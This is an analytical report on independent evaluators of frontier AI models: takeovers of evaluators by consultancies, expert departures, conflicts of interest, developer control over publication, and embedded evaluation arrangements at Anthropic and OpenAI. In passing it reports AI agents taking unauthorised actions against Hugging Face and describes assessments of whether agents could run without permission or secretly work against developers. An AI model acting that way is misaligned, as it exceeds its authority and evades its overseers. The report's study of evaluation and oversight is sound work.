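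A large government contractor may also have premises and staff already cleared for classified work. In the United States a company needs a government sponsor to get such a clearance, and a new evaluator with no government customers will find it hard to get one. Gryphon probably gained less from this than a younger company would, since it had already worked for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US military. Legal support could matter more to cyber evaluators, whose tests can break the law if they reach a system without its owner's consent. A large parent company can pay for lawyers and insurance, and may be better able to negotiate terms that protect its testers.

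Deloitte says it will combine Gryphon's experience with its own AI specialists and strategy expertise. Extra programmers and statisticians could help a small scientific team run more tests and analyse them better. They would free the virologists from some routine work, but the virologists would still have to judge virology protocols themselves.

### Whether the experts stay

These gains are worth little if the experts leave. The best evidence on departures comes from ordinary technology companies. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) used US census data to follow staff at 3,700 young high-tech firms that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. It compared about 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers hired in the usual way in the same year, matching the two groups by earnings, age and gender. In the first year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers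 left, against 12% of comparable new hires. (Somers gives 33% for the acquired workers in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, from an earlier version of the paper.) The gap became much smaller over the next two years.

Kim's explanation is that new hires choose their employer, while most acquired workers have no say in who buys the company. Acquired workers were especially likely to leave if they were high earners or had moved from an entrepreneurial firm to a less entrepreneurial one. The data do not distinguish resignations from dismissals. Kim excluded anyone who stayed with the buyer for less than two quarters, which removes many immediate redundancies but also some people who quit at once.

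A second study suggests that firms are particularly at risk of losing the specialists they acquire. Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, used more than 30 million résumés to study purchases of venture-backed companies. They also found that acquired staff left at a much higher rate than matched new hires. The difference was larger for people with senior jobs or advanced degrees, which most scientists at a biological evaluator have.

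Suppose an evaluator has three chemists, and each decides independently whether to leave. At the 12% rate for new hires, the chance of losing at least one in the first year is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%. At the 34% rate for acquired workers, it is 1 − 0.66³, or about 71%. A consultancy with thousands of similar employees can absorb such losses, but a team of three may lose its only expert on a subject.

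However, Kim compares acquired workers with the buyer's other new employees, because the study is about whether a company that wants skilled people should buy a team or hire individuals. Measuring the harm a takeover does to an evaluator would require comparing acquired workers with staff at similar firms that stayed independent. People leave independent start-ups too, so some of the 34% would probably have left anyway.

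The figures also apply to some deals better than others. Kim counted only firms less than ten years old, which would include Haize Labs but not Gryphon, founded in 2005. The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), finds a smaller gap for workers with long service, for teams whose founders stay together and for firms that the buyer keeps as separate units. Gryphon was old enough to have many long-serving staff, but Deloitte absorbed them into an existing practice. Faculty's chief executive stayed with Accenture, but in a role that covers far more than evaluation. Neither Deloitte nor Accenture appears to have published how many of the evaluators it acquired are still there.

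Where departing experts go matters as much as how many leave. Another study by Kim, *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, finds that takeovers substantially increase the rate at which acquired workers start new companies. A virologist who leaves a consultancy to start an evaluator or join AISI still tests models for the public's benefit, while one who joins a developer may test them just as well but is no longer independent of it.

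A takeover can also leave specialists with fewer potential employers. *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show that a firm may buy a start-up to remove its main competitor for specialised workers, which can leave those workers worse off. There is no sign that Deloitte or Accenture had this motive. But in a field with so few employers, a takeover could have a similar effect whatever the motive, and lower pay could discourage young scientists from entering the field.

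### Other ways to lose expertise

Experts who stay may still stop evaluating models. Gryphon's staff also do health and laboratory-safety work, which is valuable and predates the sale. Deloitte emphasised this work when it bought the company. A manager who can assign the same virologist to a long health contract or a two-week model test has a good commercial reason to choose the health contract. Beacon's reassignment of the Haize Labs team shows how far an owner can go in moving experts away from evaluations.

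Large firms also tend to take longer to approve work, because they have to check new projects for legal risks and for conflicts with other clients. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers demand evaluation results on very short deadlines. If an evaluator has two weeks with a model and the parent firm spends one of them on approvals, the experts have only one week to look for problems. A standing contract could reduce the delay, because the firm settles most of these questions in advance.

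A new owner may also publish less. In a statement to the Senate forum, Casagrande told other evaluators how often to repeat a question and why to compare a model with its predecessors. Gryphon also published work on other subjects, including an estimate that private organisations do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. A consultancy might choose to sell such methods and data rather than publish them. Other evaluators would then learn less from its tests, though the tests themselves would be no worse. Deloitte still promotes Gryphon's earlier reports, and nobody appears to have checked whether the team has published less since the sale.

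### Whether automated tests reduce the need for experts

Losing these experts would matter less if software could do their job. Automated tests can run overnight on every new version of a model and apply the same standard each time, whereas experts' standards vary. Those who tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached mixed conclusions, according to Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the choice of red-teamers can significantly change what a red team finds.

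Automated tests can even capture some tacit knowledge. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test often explicitly relies on such knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, and its questions are meant to have no answers on the internet, but virologists had to write them. Experts also wrote the rubric for Reflection's trial, identifying 14 things a workable protocol should contain and deciding how much each mattered. The British government asked for help calibrating automated graders in the tender for its larger Deloitte contract, DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), so it was paying experts partly to make the automation reliable.

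Newer methods are meant to copy the experts' reasoning as well as their answers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes AI judges that apply standards drawn from networks of specialists. These judges matched the experts' consensus and did much better than judges without this calibration. But they were tested on the sources and neutrality of news reporting, where an expert can check an answer by reading it. Checking whether a biological protocol works ultimately requires a laboratory.

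Automated red-teaming works best when someone has already specified the threat. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that it finds more weaknesses than people do, faster and more cheaply, on several standard tests, but objects that these tests cover a fixed set of threats and give no information about others. Gryphon's workshops addressed this problem by asking experts what developers had failed to consider. More capable models may be able to suggest new threats, but someone still has to judge which are realistic.

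So far, stronger models have made the rarest experts more important. An experienced biologist can judge whether a model helps a novice, but judging whether it can replace a world-leading specialist takes someone close to that level. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that many current tests measure help to novices and so reveal little about this higher threshold. It recommends building a network of experts in biosecurity, biological weapons and biodefence. Automated tests are not keeping up either. MCNAIR found in September that Anthropic had introduced no new ones for the higher threshold since late May.

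Automation therefore reduces the hours experts spend on each model more than it reduces the need for experts. This suits a large firm, which can afford engineers to turn a virologist's knowledge into software and can then use that software for many clients. But the software would keep producing scores after the virologist left, and a client might not notice for some time that nobody was updating the questions.

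## How does depending on a returning client affect what an evaluator reports?

A specialist evaluator can keep all its experts and still fail the public if it softens their findings. The most common reason to soften them is that the evaluator wants to work with the developer again. Few companies train frontier models, so almost every developer an evaluator works for is a repeat client, meaning one whose future contracts or access the evaluator hopes to keep.

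### Why a harsh finding has a private cost

The developer chooses who tests its models and often pays for the testing. It also decides what the evaluator can access, including whether it can test a version without safeguards and for how long. An evaluator whose report delays a release, or shows that the developer's own tests missed something, risks not being asked to test the next model. It bears that loss alone, even though everyone else benefits from the warning.

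Some invented figures show how the calculation might go. An evaluator expects to earn $5 million from a developer over the next few years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work by 20 percentage points. The report then costs the evaluator $1 million on average. If the evaluator softens it, there is a 5% chance that outsiders find out, and the damage to its reputation would cost $10 million, or $500,000 on average. So on money alone it does better to soften the report, and would do so until the chance of discovery rose above 10%. In general, softening pays when

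d × V > q × L

where V is the value of the developer's future work, d is the added chance of losing it after a harsh report, L is the loss if the softening comes to light, and q is the chance that it does.

Few evaluators would reason so coldly, and many took up this work because the dangers worry them. The pressure is more likely to affect small decisions, such as which result to put in the summary or whether to ask for another week of testing. The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the evaluator already knows that the developer chooses who evaluates its next model.

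Some alarming results suit developers. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that dramatic findings about what a model can do attract attention for the evaluator and also benefit the developer by suggesting that its model is powerful. A developer may be happy to read that its model outscores virologists. It has more to lose from a finding that the model has crossed a threshold requiring costly safeguards, or that its existing safeguards do not work, so those are the findings an evaluator is most at risk of softening.

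### Why unpaid evaluators depend on developers too

Refusing payment from developers removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on them. The non-profit METR is funded by donations and, according to its *Updates*, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR discloses that developers still give it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. Donors can replace lost fees, but they can't supply unreleased models or developers' internal records.

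METR also has repeat clients. Its list of publications includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, monitoring systems and risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. SecureBio similarly depends on the developer whenever it wants to test a model before release. Either organisation could buy access to the public version, but it would then lose access to the version without safeguards, the time to test the model before release and the chance to question the developer's staff.

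METR itself has given an unusually frank account of what this does to an evaluator. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, to judge whether those agents could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. A footnote to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, explains that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions as it went on. It gives several examples:

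- Any company could leave the pilot silently, up to the point where it approved the use of its private information.
- METR set a relatively high bar for objecting when companies asked for redactions. Some interesting supporting details disappeared without any note in the text.
- In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.
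- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report. Some of these choices are also defensible. Any careful author leaves out unsupported claims, though readers can't tell whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard. The silent exit is more troubling, because the public would never have known if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn when the results looked bad. By avoiding comparisons, METR also withheld which developer was doing worst, which customers and regulators would very much like to know. It made all these concessions even though no fee was at stake.

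METR has also publicly disagreed with a repeat client. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but said several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

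In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

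An evaluator afraid of its client would have kept quiet about these disagreements, but in both reviews METR accepted the developer's main conclusion that the risk was low. The pressure on an evaluator would be greatest if it found a model too dangerous for the release its developer had planned. There appears to be no public case yet of an evaluator with regular access announcing such a finding.

### The dispute over who controls publication

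An evaluator can be willing to report a problem but lack the right to. For much of 2026, developers could block or edit reports by the evaluators they gave access to. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto their METR review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. After it commented, the reviewers changed some wording and improved a method but kept all their conclusions.

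OpenAI's comments led to changes in an earlier report about its own agents. In August, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation into how OpenAI's agents had taken unauthorised actions against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and saw records of more than a thousand agent runs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). They acknowledged changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments, but said that the report identified every omission relevant to their conclusions. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a change of emphasis corrects a misleading impression or obscures an accurate one.

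In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations.

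The companies' demands apparently changed while Reuters was reporting the story. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

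Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company also gave up its veto over METR's reports (see also Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table compares the public terms.

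| Arrangement | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier reviews for Anthropic | Veto the review or redact any part | Disclose that these rights exist and how Anthropic used them |
| METR inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Require redactions in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Publish without a veto, and state whether it thinks the redactions justified |
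| New evaluators at Anthropic | Review and approve reports for an initial period | Not known |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how the redactions affect its conclusions |

Сизов (2026) describes the terms for METR in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, and Mowshowitz (2026) describes those for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It is unclear whether Anthropic counts Accenture as a new evaluator, since Faculty had tested Anthropic's models before Accenture bought Faculty.

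Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. Apollo cannot publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which limits the reporting considerably. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but readers probably wouldn't learn what the point was.

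METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to give. Transluce is the fourth partner, and OpenAI says the first assessments will all focus on alignment and safeguards.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

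Like NPR, Mowshowitz thinks the access is narrower than Altman promised, though he welcomes the choice of partners. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

None of these OpenAI assessments tests whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons. Redactions in such a test would be harder to judge, because an honest evaluator and an embarrassed developer would both want to remove details of how the model had helped with a pathogen. A heavily redacted report might therefore mean that the findings were dangerous to publish, or that they were bad for the developer.

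### Trade secrets and the case against secrecy

Developers argue for redaction because they let outsiders see so much. An evaluator's staff working inside a developer could carry its methods to a competitor, and without protection against that, developers might refuse close access. There is also a safety argument, because a published research method could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as a compromise in which evaluators see information that would be useful to competitors or malicious actors, and the public gets the evaluators' evidence and reasoned conclusions.

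METR's first report from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Its staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

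METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The statement also gives Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the narrow categories the company had announced three weeks earlier. The work had begun in August, before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

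A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December because the missing material was highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity justified not publishing the material but did not rule out sharing it with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger. A confidential copy might leak, but sharing one carries far less risk of exposure than publication, and it would let someone other than the developer and its chosen evaluator examine the evidence.

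A developer's most valuable secrets are sometimes also the best evidence that its model is dangerous. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the two can overlap, which leads to arguments and redactions. Even a developer that sincerely wants to protect a training method might remove the fact that would have persuaded readers its model was dangerous.

Some of the proposed protections could also make evaluators more dependent on their clients. One idea in the negotiations was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would reduce leaks, but a small evaluator with a single team would then depend on a single client. Another idea was for the developer's employees to observe the evaluators at work, which could make other employees less willing to tell the evaluators about problems.

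Some critics think better publication terms would not be enough. In September, before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. Gyges's most serious objection was that some METR staff had strong social ties to AI company staff, as METR disclosed. Gyges also noted that METR had only about 35 employees, that free tokens are worth a great deal of money, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but banks can't remove those inspectors.

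The point about tokens seems the weakest of these, since METR needs them to do the tests and Gyges does not suggest that METR resells them. The point about ending the arrangement still holds under the October terms, because although Anthropic can no longer veto a METR report, nothing public requires it to invite METR back after a damaging one.

### Evidence from pollution and factory audits

Nobody has run an experiment on whether AI evaluators report more candidly when the developer no longer chooses them, but economists have run one on pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes their experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India. Certain industrial plants there had to commission a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

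The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. They chose an auditor for each of these plants at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers later repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a difference in skill can't explain the result. Plants under the new system responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard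 deviations.

In the earlier formula, random assignment reduced d, because auditors no longer lost a client by reporting harshly, and the repeat measurements raised q. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. This matters for AI because some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others. An engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument, but repeating a biological evaluation takes scarce experts, who would need the developer's permission to use the unreleased model.

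Gujarat's auditors also differed from AI evaluators in ways that probably made them much more likely to miss or hide violations. They sold a routine service to plants that mostly wanted a passing report, whereas a virologist who tests models may care a great deal about the result. But the experiment shows that the same professionals can behave quite differently when they answer to someone else.

A second study separates the effect of payment from that of familiarity, which is useful because METR avoids payment but not familiarity. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries. Global brands use such audits to check whether their suppliers employ children, underpay workers or run unsafe buildings. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and also when an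 individual auditor had visited the factory before.

This study was observational, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. It is weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat experiment, though it covers far more audits and places. Its result on familiarity suggests that even an evaluator the developer does not pay could become more lenient after months of sharing an office with the people whose work it judges.

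### Whether knowledge and reputation make up for it

The best argument for long relationships is that they help evaluators find more. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed only because the company had given it the private one. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Long relationships may also bring more editorial freedom, since Anthropic says it gives established evaluators more control over their reports than it gives new evaluators. Under the quality formula, a returning evaluator could lose some candour and still produce a better evaluation.

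However, the factory study suggests that some of this benefit doesn't require the same person to return. More experienced and better-trained teams reported more violations, while auditors who already knew the factory reported fewer. AI evaluators can't separate general experience from familiarity with one client as easily, because there are few developers and each has its own internal systems. A new team might spend much of a short assessment learning where to look, and rules on rotating staff would have to allow for this.

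Reputation, the other common defence, works only if someone can catch an evaluator hiding a danger. An evaluator that is caught may never get work again, which gives it a strong reason to be honest. Investors eventually learn that a company's accounts were false when it runs out of money, but a model can be dangerous for years without anyone misusing it, and even after an attack it may be impossible to tell whether the evaluator should have foreseen it. Outsiders usually can't repeat the test, so q stays low.

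The effect of reputation also depends on who funds the evaluator. METR's donors presumably want candour and might withdraw their support if a report looked like a favour to Anthropic. A commercial evaluator earns its money from developers, who may value a reputation for thoroughness but also one for being easy to work with. The auditors in Gujarat had reputations too, but the plants that hired them had little use for an auditor that found violations. Developers have better reasons than those plants to want the truth, since they would face lawsuits and regulation if their model contributed to a disaster. Those reasons are strongest for dangers the developer did not know about, and weaker for those it has already decided to accept.

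### What a takeover adds and removes

A takeover makes the evaluator less dependent on the developer's fees. A small company that loses one of its few frontier clients over a critical report may have to dismiss the scientists who wrote it. A consultancy the size of Deloitte would lose only a tiny share of its income and could keep paying them. It could also afford to turn down a contract that gave the developer a veto, while a company short of money might accept one.

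Gryphon and Faculty were already commercial firms with developers among their clients before they were sold, so the change was smaller than the contrast with METR can make it look. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic also pays Accenture for its current evaluation work and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

The new owner's money doesn't solve the problem of access, because Deloitte needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, just as Gryphon did. But if developers insist that an embedded team work at only one of them, a large owner has an advantage. It could staff separate teams for different developers, so its whole business would not depend on one developer's invitation.

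However, the owner may have more to lose than the evaluation contract, because it may also hope to sell the developer other services or keep a commercial partnership with it. V then covers the whole relationship. The scientists may not know how large that relationship is, and the executive responsible for it may outrank them.

The change in who decides a report's wording could matter as much as the money. METR, whose main purpose is evaluation, chose both to make concessions to developers and to tell its readers about them. In a large firm, lawyers and client managers may also have a say in the wording, and they have less reason to disclose what they took out. Neither Deloitte nor Accenture appears to have published anything comparable to METR's footnote, so outsiders can't tell whether their evaluators make more or fewer concessions than METR does.

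## What changes when the evaluator's owner sells other services or products?

A small specialist evaluator that upsets a developer mainly risks its testing income and its access to the developer's models. A large owner also sells other things, and its evaluators' findings can raise or lower those sales. If they find that a model is dangerous, a consultancy that installs it for companies may lose work, while a vendor that sells protection against AI attacks may gain sales. A developer that owns a testing firm wants its own models to do well and may not mind if a competitor's do badly.

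Bundled services are the advice, software or deployment work that a firm sells alongside its evaluations. Financial regulators have worried for decades about auditors selling such services, and there is now a large example in AI.

### Accenture's deal with Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's frontier models from inside Anthropic. Six days earlier, Amodei had urged developers to slow down and to give independent evaluators more access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the deal as a step towards keeping Amodei's promise to embed evaluators.

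Faculty, which Accenture finished buying six months earlier, leads the work. Its staff will red-team models, test safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which look for goals or behaviour the developer did not intend. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to employees. They can then check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, and can report incidents.

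Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) described them as "committing" the money, but Anthropic used the weaker word "expect". Anthropic does not appear to have published how much of its share will go to Accenture, other evaluators, computing power or its own staff.

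Anthropic acknowledged that there was no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. According to Stanciuc, it pays Accenture directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer does not exist yet. That is a reasonable excuse for starting this way, but it weakens the longer the arrangement lasts, especially since Anthropic can afford to help set up a pooled fund.

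The deal is not exclusive. Both companies plan to work with other evaluators and developers in similar roles, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026). By mid-October Anthropic was also working with METR and SecureBio and in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Softening a finding is riskier for an evaluator when another evaluator might report it, but that requires both to examine the same thing. METR's first report from inside Anthropic was about the speed of AI research, and SecureBio specialises in biology. If Accenture is the only outsider testing a particular safeguard, the others can't easily tell whether it has described the results fairly.

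Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the firm helps businesses and governments deploy AI and knows how they use it in practice. That knowledge should improve some tests. Someone who has connected AI agents to a bank's systems knows which permissions the bank's staff tend to grant, and can build a more realistic test of what a misbehaving agent could do with them. Such knowledge is much less useful for judging whether a model could help someone recover a virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic's announcement didn't specifically mention biological or chemical testing, so it is unclear how much dangerous-capability evaluation Accenture will do.

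Faculty's experience of testing models before release and Accenture's size are more relevant. Anthropic wants evaluators who can follow many models and decisions at once, and few organisations could hire people for this as quickly as Accenture, which is far larger than METR.

### What Accenture earns from Claude

Accenture was already one of Anthropic's main business partners. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, an Accenture division with dedicated teams that help companies adopt Claude. Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Amodei called this "our largest ever deployment". The companies also agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture to design new Claude products.

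Accenture is a customer of Anthropic, sells services built on its models and is now paid to evaluate them. Neither company appears to have published what the deployment work earns, so the figures here are a rough estimate. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year and nearly 800,000 employees, or roughly $90,000 per employee. If the 30,000 trained staff worked only on Claude projects and brought in the average revenue, they would generate about $2.7 billion a year. Anthropic's minimum of $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, even if Accenture receives all of it. Deployment would therefore bring in more than that minimum if those staff spent more than about 7% of their time on it.

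Investors also seem to have thought that the deal was worth more than the evaluation fees. Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading, Reuters reported, although $200 million is only about 0.3% of its yearly revenue. Investors may have expected evaluation to become a large new market, or they may have seen the deal as a sign that Accenture and Anthropic were growing closer. If the shares rose because of the closer relationship, Accenture's executives have another reason to keep it friendly.

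However, if Accenture quarrelled with Anthropic, it could replace some of the lost Claude revenue by moving many of its Claude staff to projects that use other models. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). By March 2026 OpenAI had also enlisted Accenture, Boston Consulting Group, Capgemini and McKinsey to help companies adopt its agent platform, as The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports.

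Anthropic also needs Accenture. Constellation Research argued that both developers would have to rely on such partners to grow, because putting AI to work in a large company is hard. Having a large owner is therefore a real advantage for an evaluator. Anthropic would hurt its own business by punishing Accenture over a critical report, but it could drop a small evaluator at almost no commercial cost.

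But a harsh finding could cost Accenture money even if Anthropic didn't resent it. The December partnership included products for life-science companies, in which Claude would help researchers "generate experimental protocols". Biological evaluators test for a dangerous version of the same ability. If they found that a model had crossed a threshold, or that its safeguards were too weak, Anthropic might block more biology requests, including some from legitimate laboratories. The products would then be less useful to Accenture's customers, and Accenture might sell less of them.

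The earlier formula for when softening pays covers only what the developer might take away. With the owner's other sales included, softening a report pays when

d × V + S > q × L

The new term, S, is what the owner would lose in sales because customers became more cautious or the product became more restricted.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer's future business (V) is worth $500 million, that a harsh report raises the chance of losing it (d) by 2 percentage points, and that S is $20 million. A harsh report then costs the owner $30 million on average. A large consultancy also risks large losses from a scandal, because clients in all its other businesses rely on its word. If being caught softening a report would cost it $2 billion (L), the owner does better financially by reporting honestly unless the chance of discovery (q) is below 1.5%.

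The calculation treats the firm as a single person, but the losses would fall on different people. A manager with a yearly sales target would feel the $20 million loss at once. A scandal might come years later, when that manager has a different job, and the whole firm would bear the damage. How Accenture handles this depends on who can change Faculty's reports and whose pay depends on selling Claude, and Accenture does not appear to have published either. Faculty's former chief executive is now Accenture's chief technology officer, with wider responsibilities at a company that sells Claude projects.

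### Whether Accenture counts as independent

In October, Anthropic set out what it wants from evaluators, including expertise and independence. Independence meant that they should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture easily passes the financial test if dependence means a large share of income. But a test based on share of income is stricter on small evaluators than on large ones. An evaluator that earns $2 million of its $4 million income from Anthropic plainly depends on it. Accenture could earn $200 million from Anthropic and hardly depend on it, although the people running its Anthropic business would have far more money to protect. The operational test is harder to apply. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers use Claude Code, but they could switch to a competitor's tool with some expense and effort.

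A similar dispute arose in auditing when Ernst & Young audited PeopleSoft while its own consultants earned fees for installing PeopleSoft's software at other companies. In *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2004), a judge at the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that this business relationship had broken the rules on auditor independence, and barred the firm from taking on new listed audit clients for six months. The ruling did not depend on any error in PeopleSoft's accounts. No such rule covers AI evaluation, but Accenture is in much the same position, because it checks a company whose products it is paid to install elsewhere.

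Accenture's ties to OpenAI and other developers make it less dependent on Anthropic, and might even tempt it to be harder on one developer than on another. But it still has a financial interest in the industry as a whole, because it makes money when companies adopt AI quickly, whoever made the model. A finding that frontier models in general were unsafe to deploy would hurt that business, and switching to another developer wouldn't help.

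METR's terms allowed it to tell readers whether its November findings depended on material that Anthropic had redacted. No comparable terms for Accenture appear to be public, and its embedded team does not appear to have published a report by early December. It is too early to infer anything from the lack of a report, but the first one should show whether Accenture has the same freedom.

Deloitte has similar commercial ties. In October 2025 it announced that it would give more than 470,000 staff access to Claude, and Anthropic has since listed it with Accenture and PwC among its consulting partners. Deloitte was therefore already a major Anthropic customer when its specialists red-teamed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Nothing suggests that this affected their view, which the public has seen only in Anthropic's short summary.

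Unlike Accenture, Deloitte has a large audit business, so it already has staff and procedures for checking conflicts of interest. But those procedures exist to protect its audits, and unless Deloitte chose to apply them to AI evaluations too, they wouldn't stop it from evaluating a developer's models while also installing them at other companies.

### What consulting fees did to financial audits

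The best evidence on bundled services comes from auditors who sold consulting to the companies they audited. In 2001, American listed companies began disclosing how much they paid their auditors for audits and for other work. Two well-known studies of the first disclosures reached opposite conclusions.

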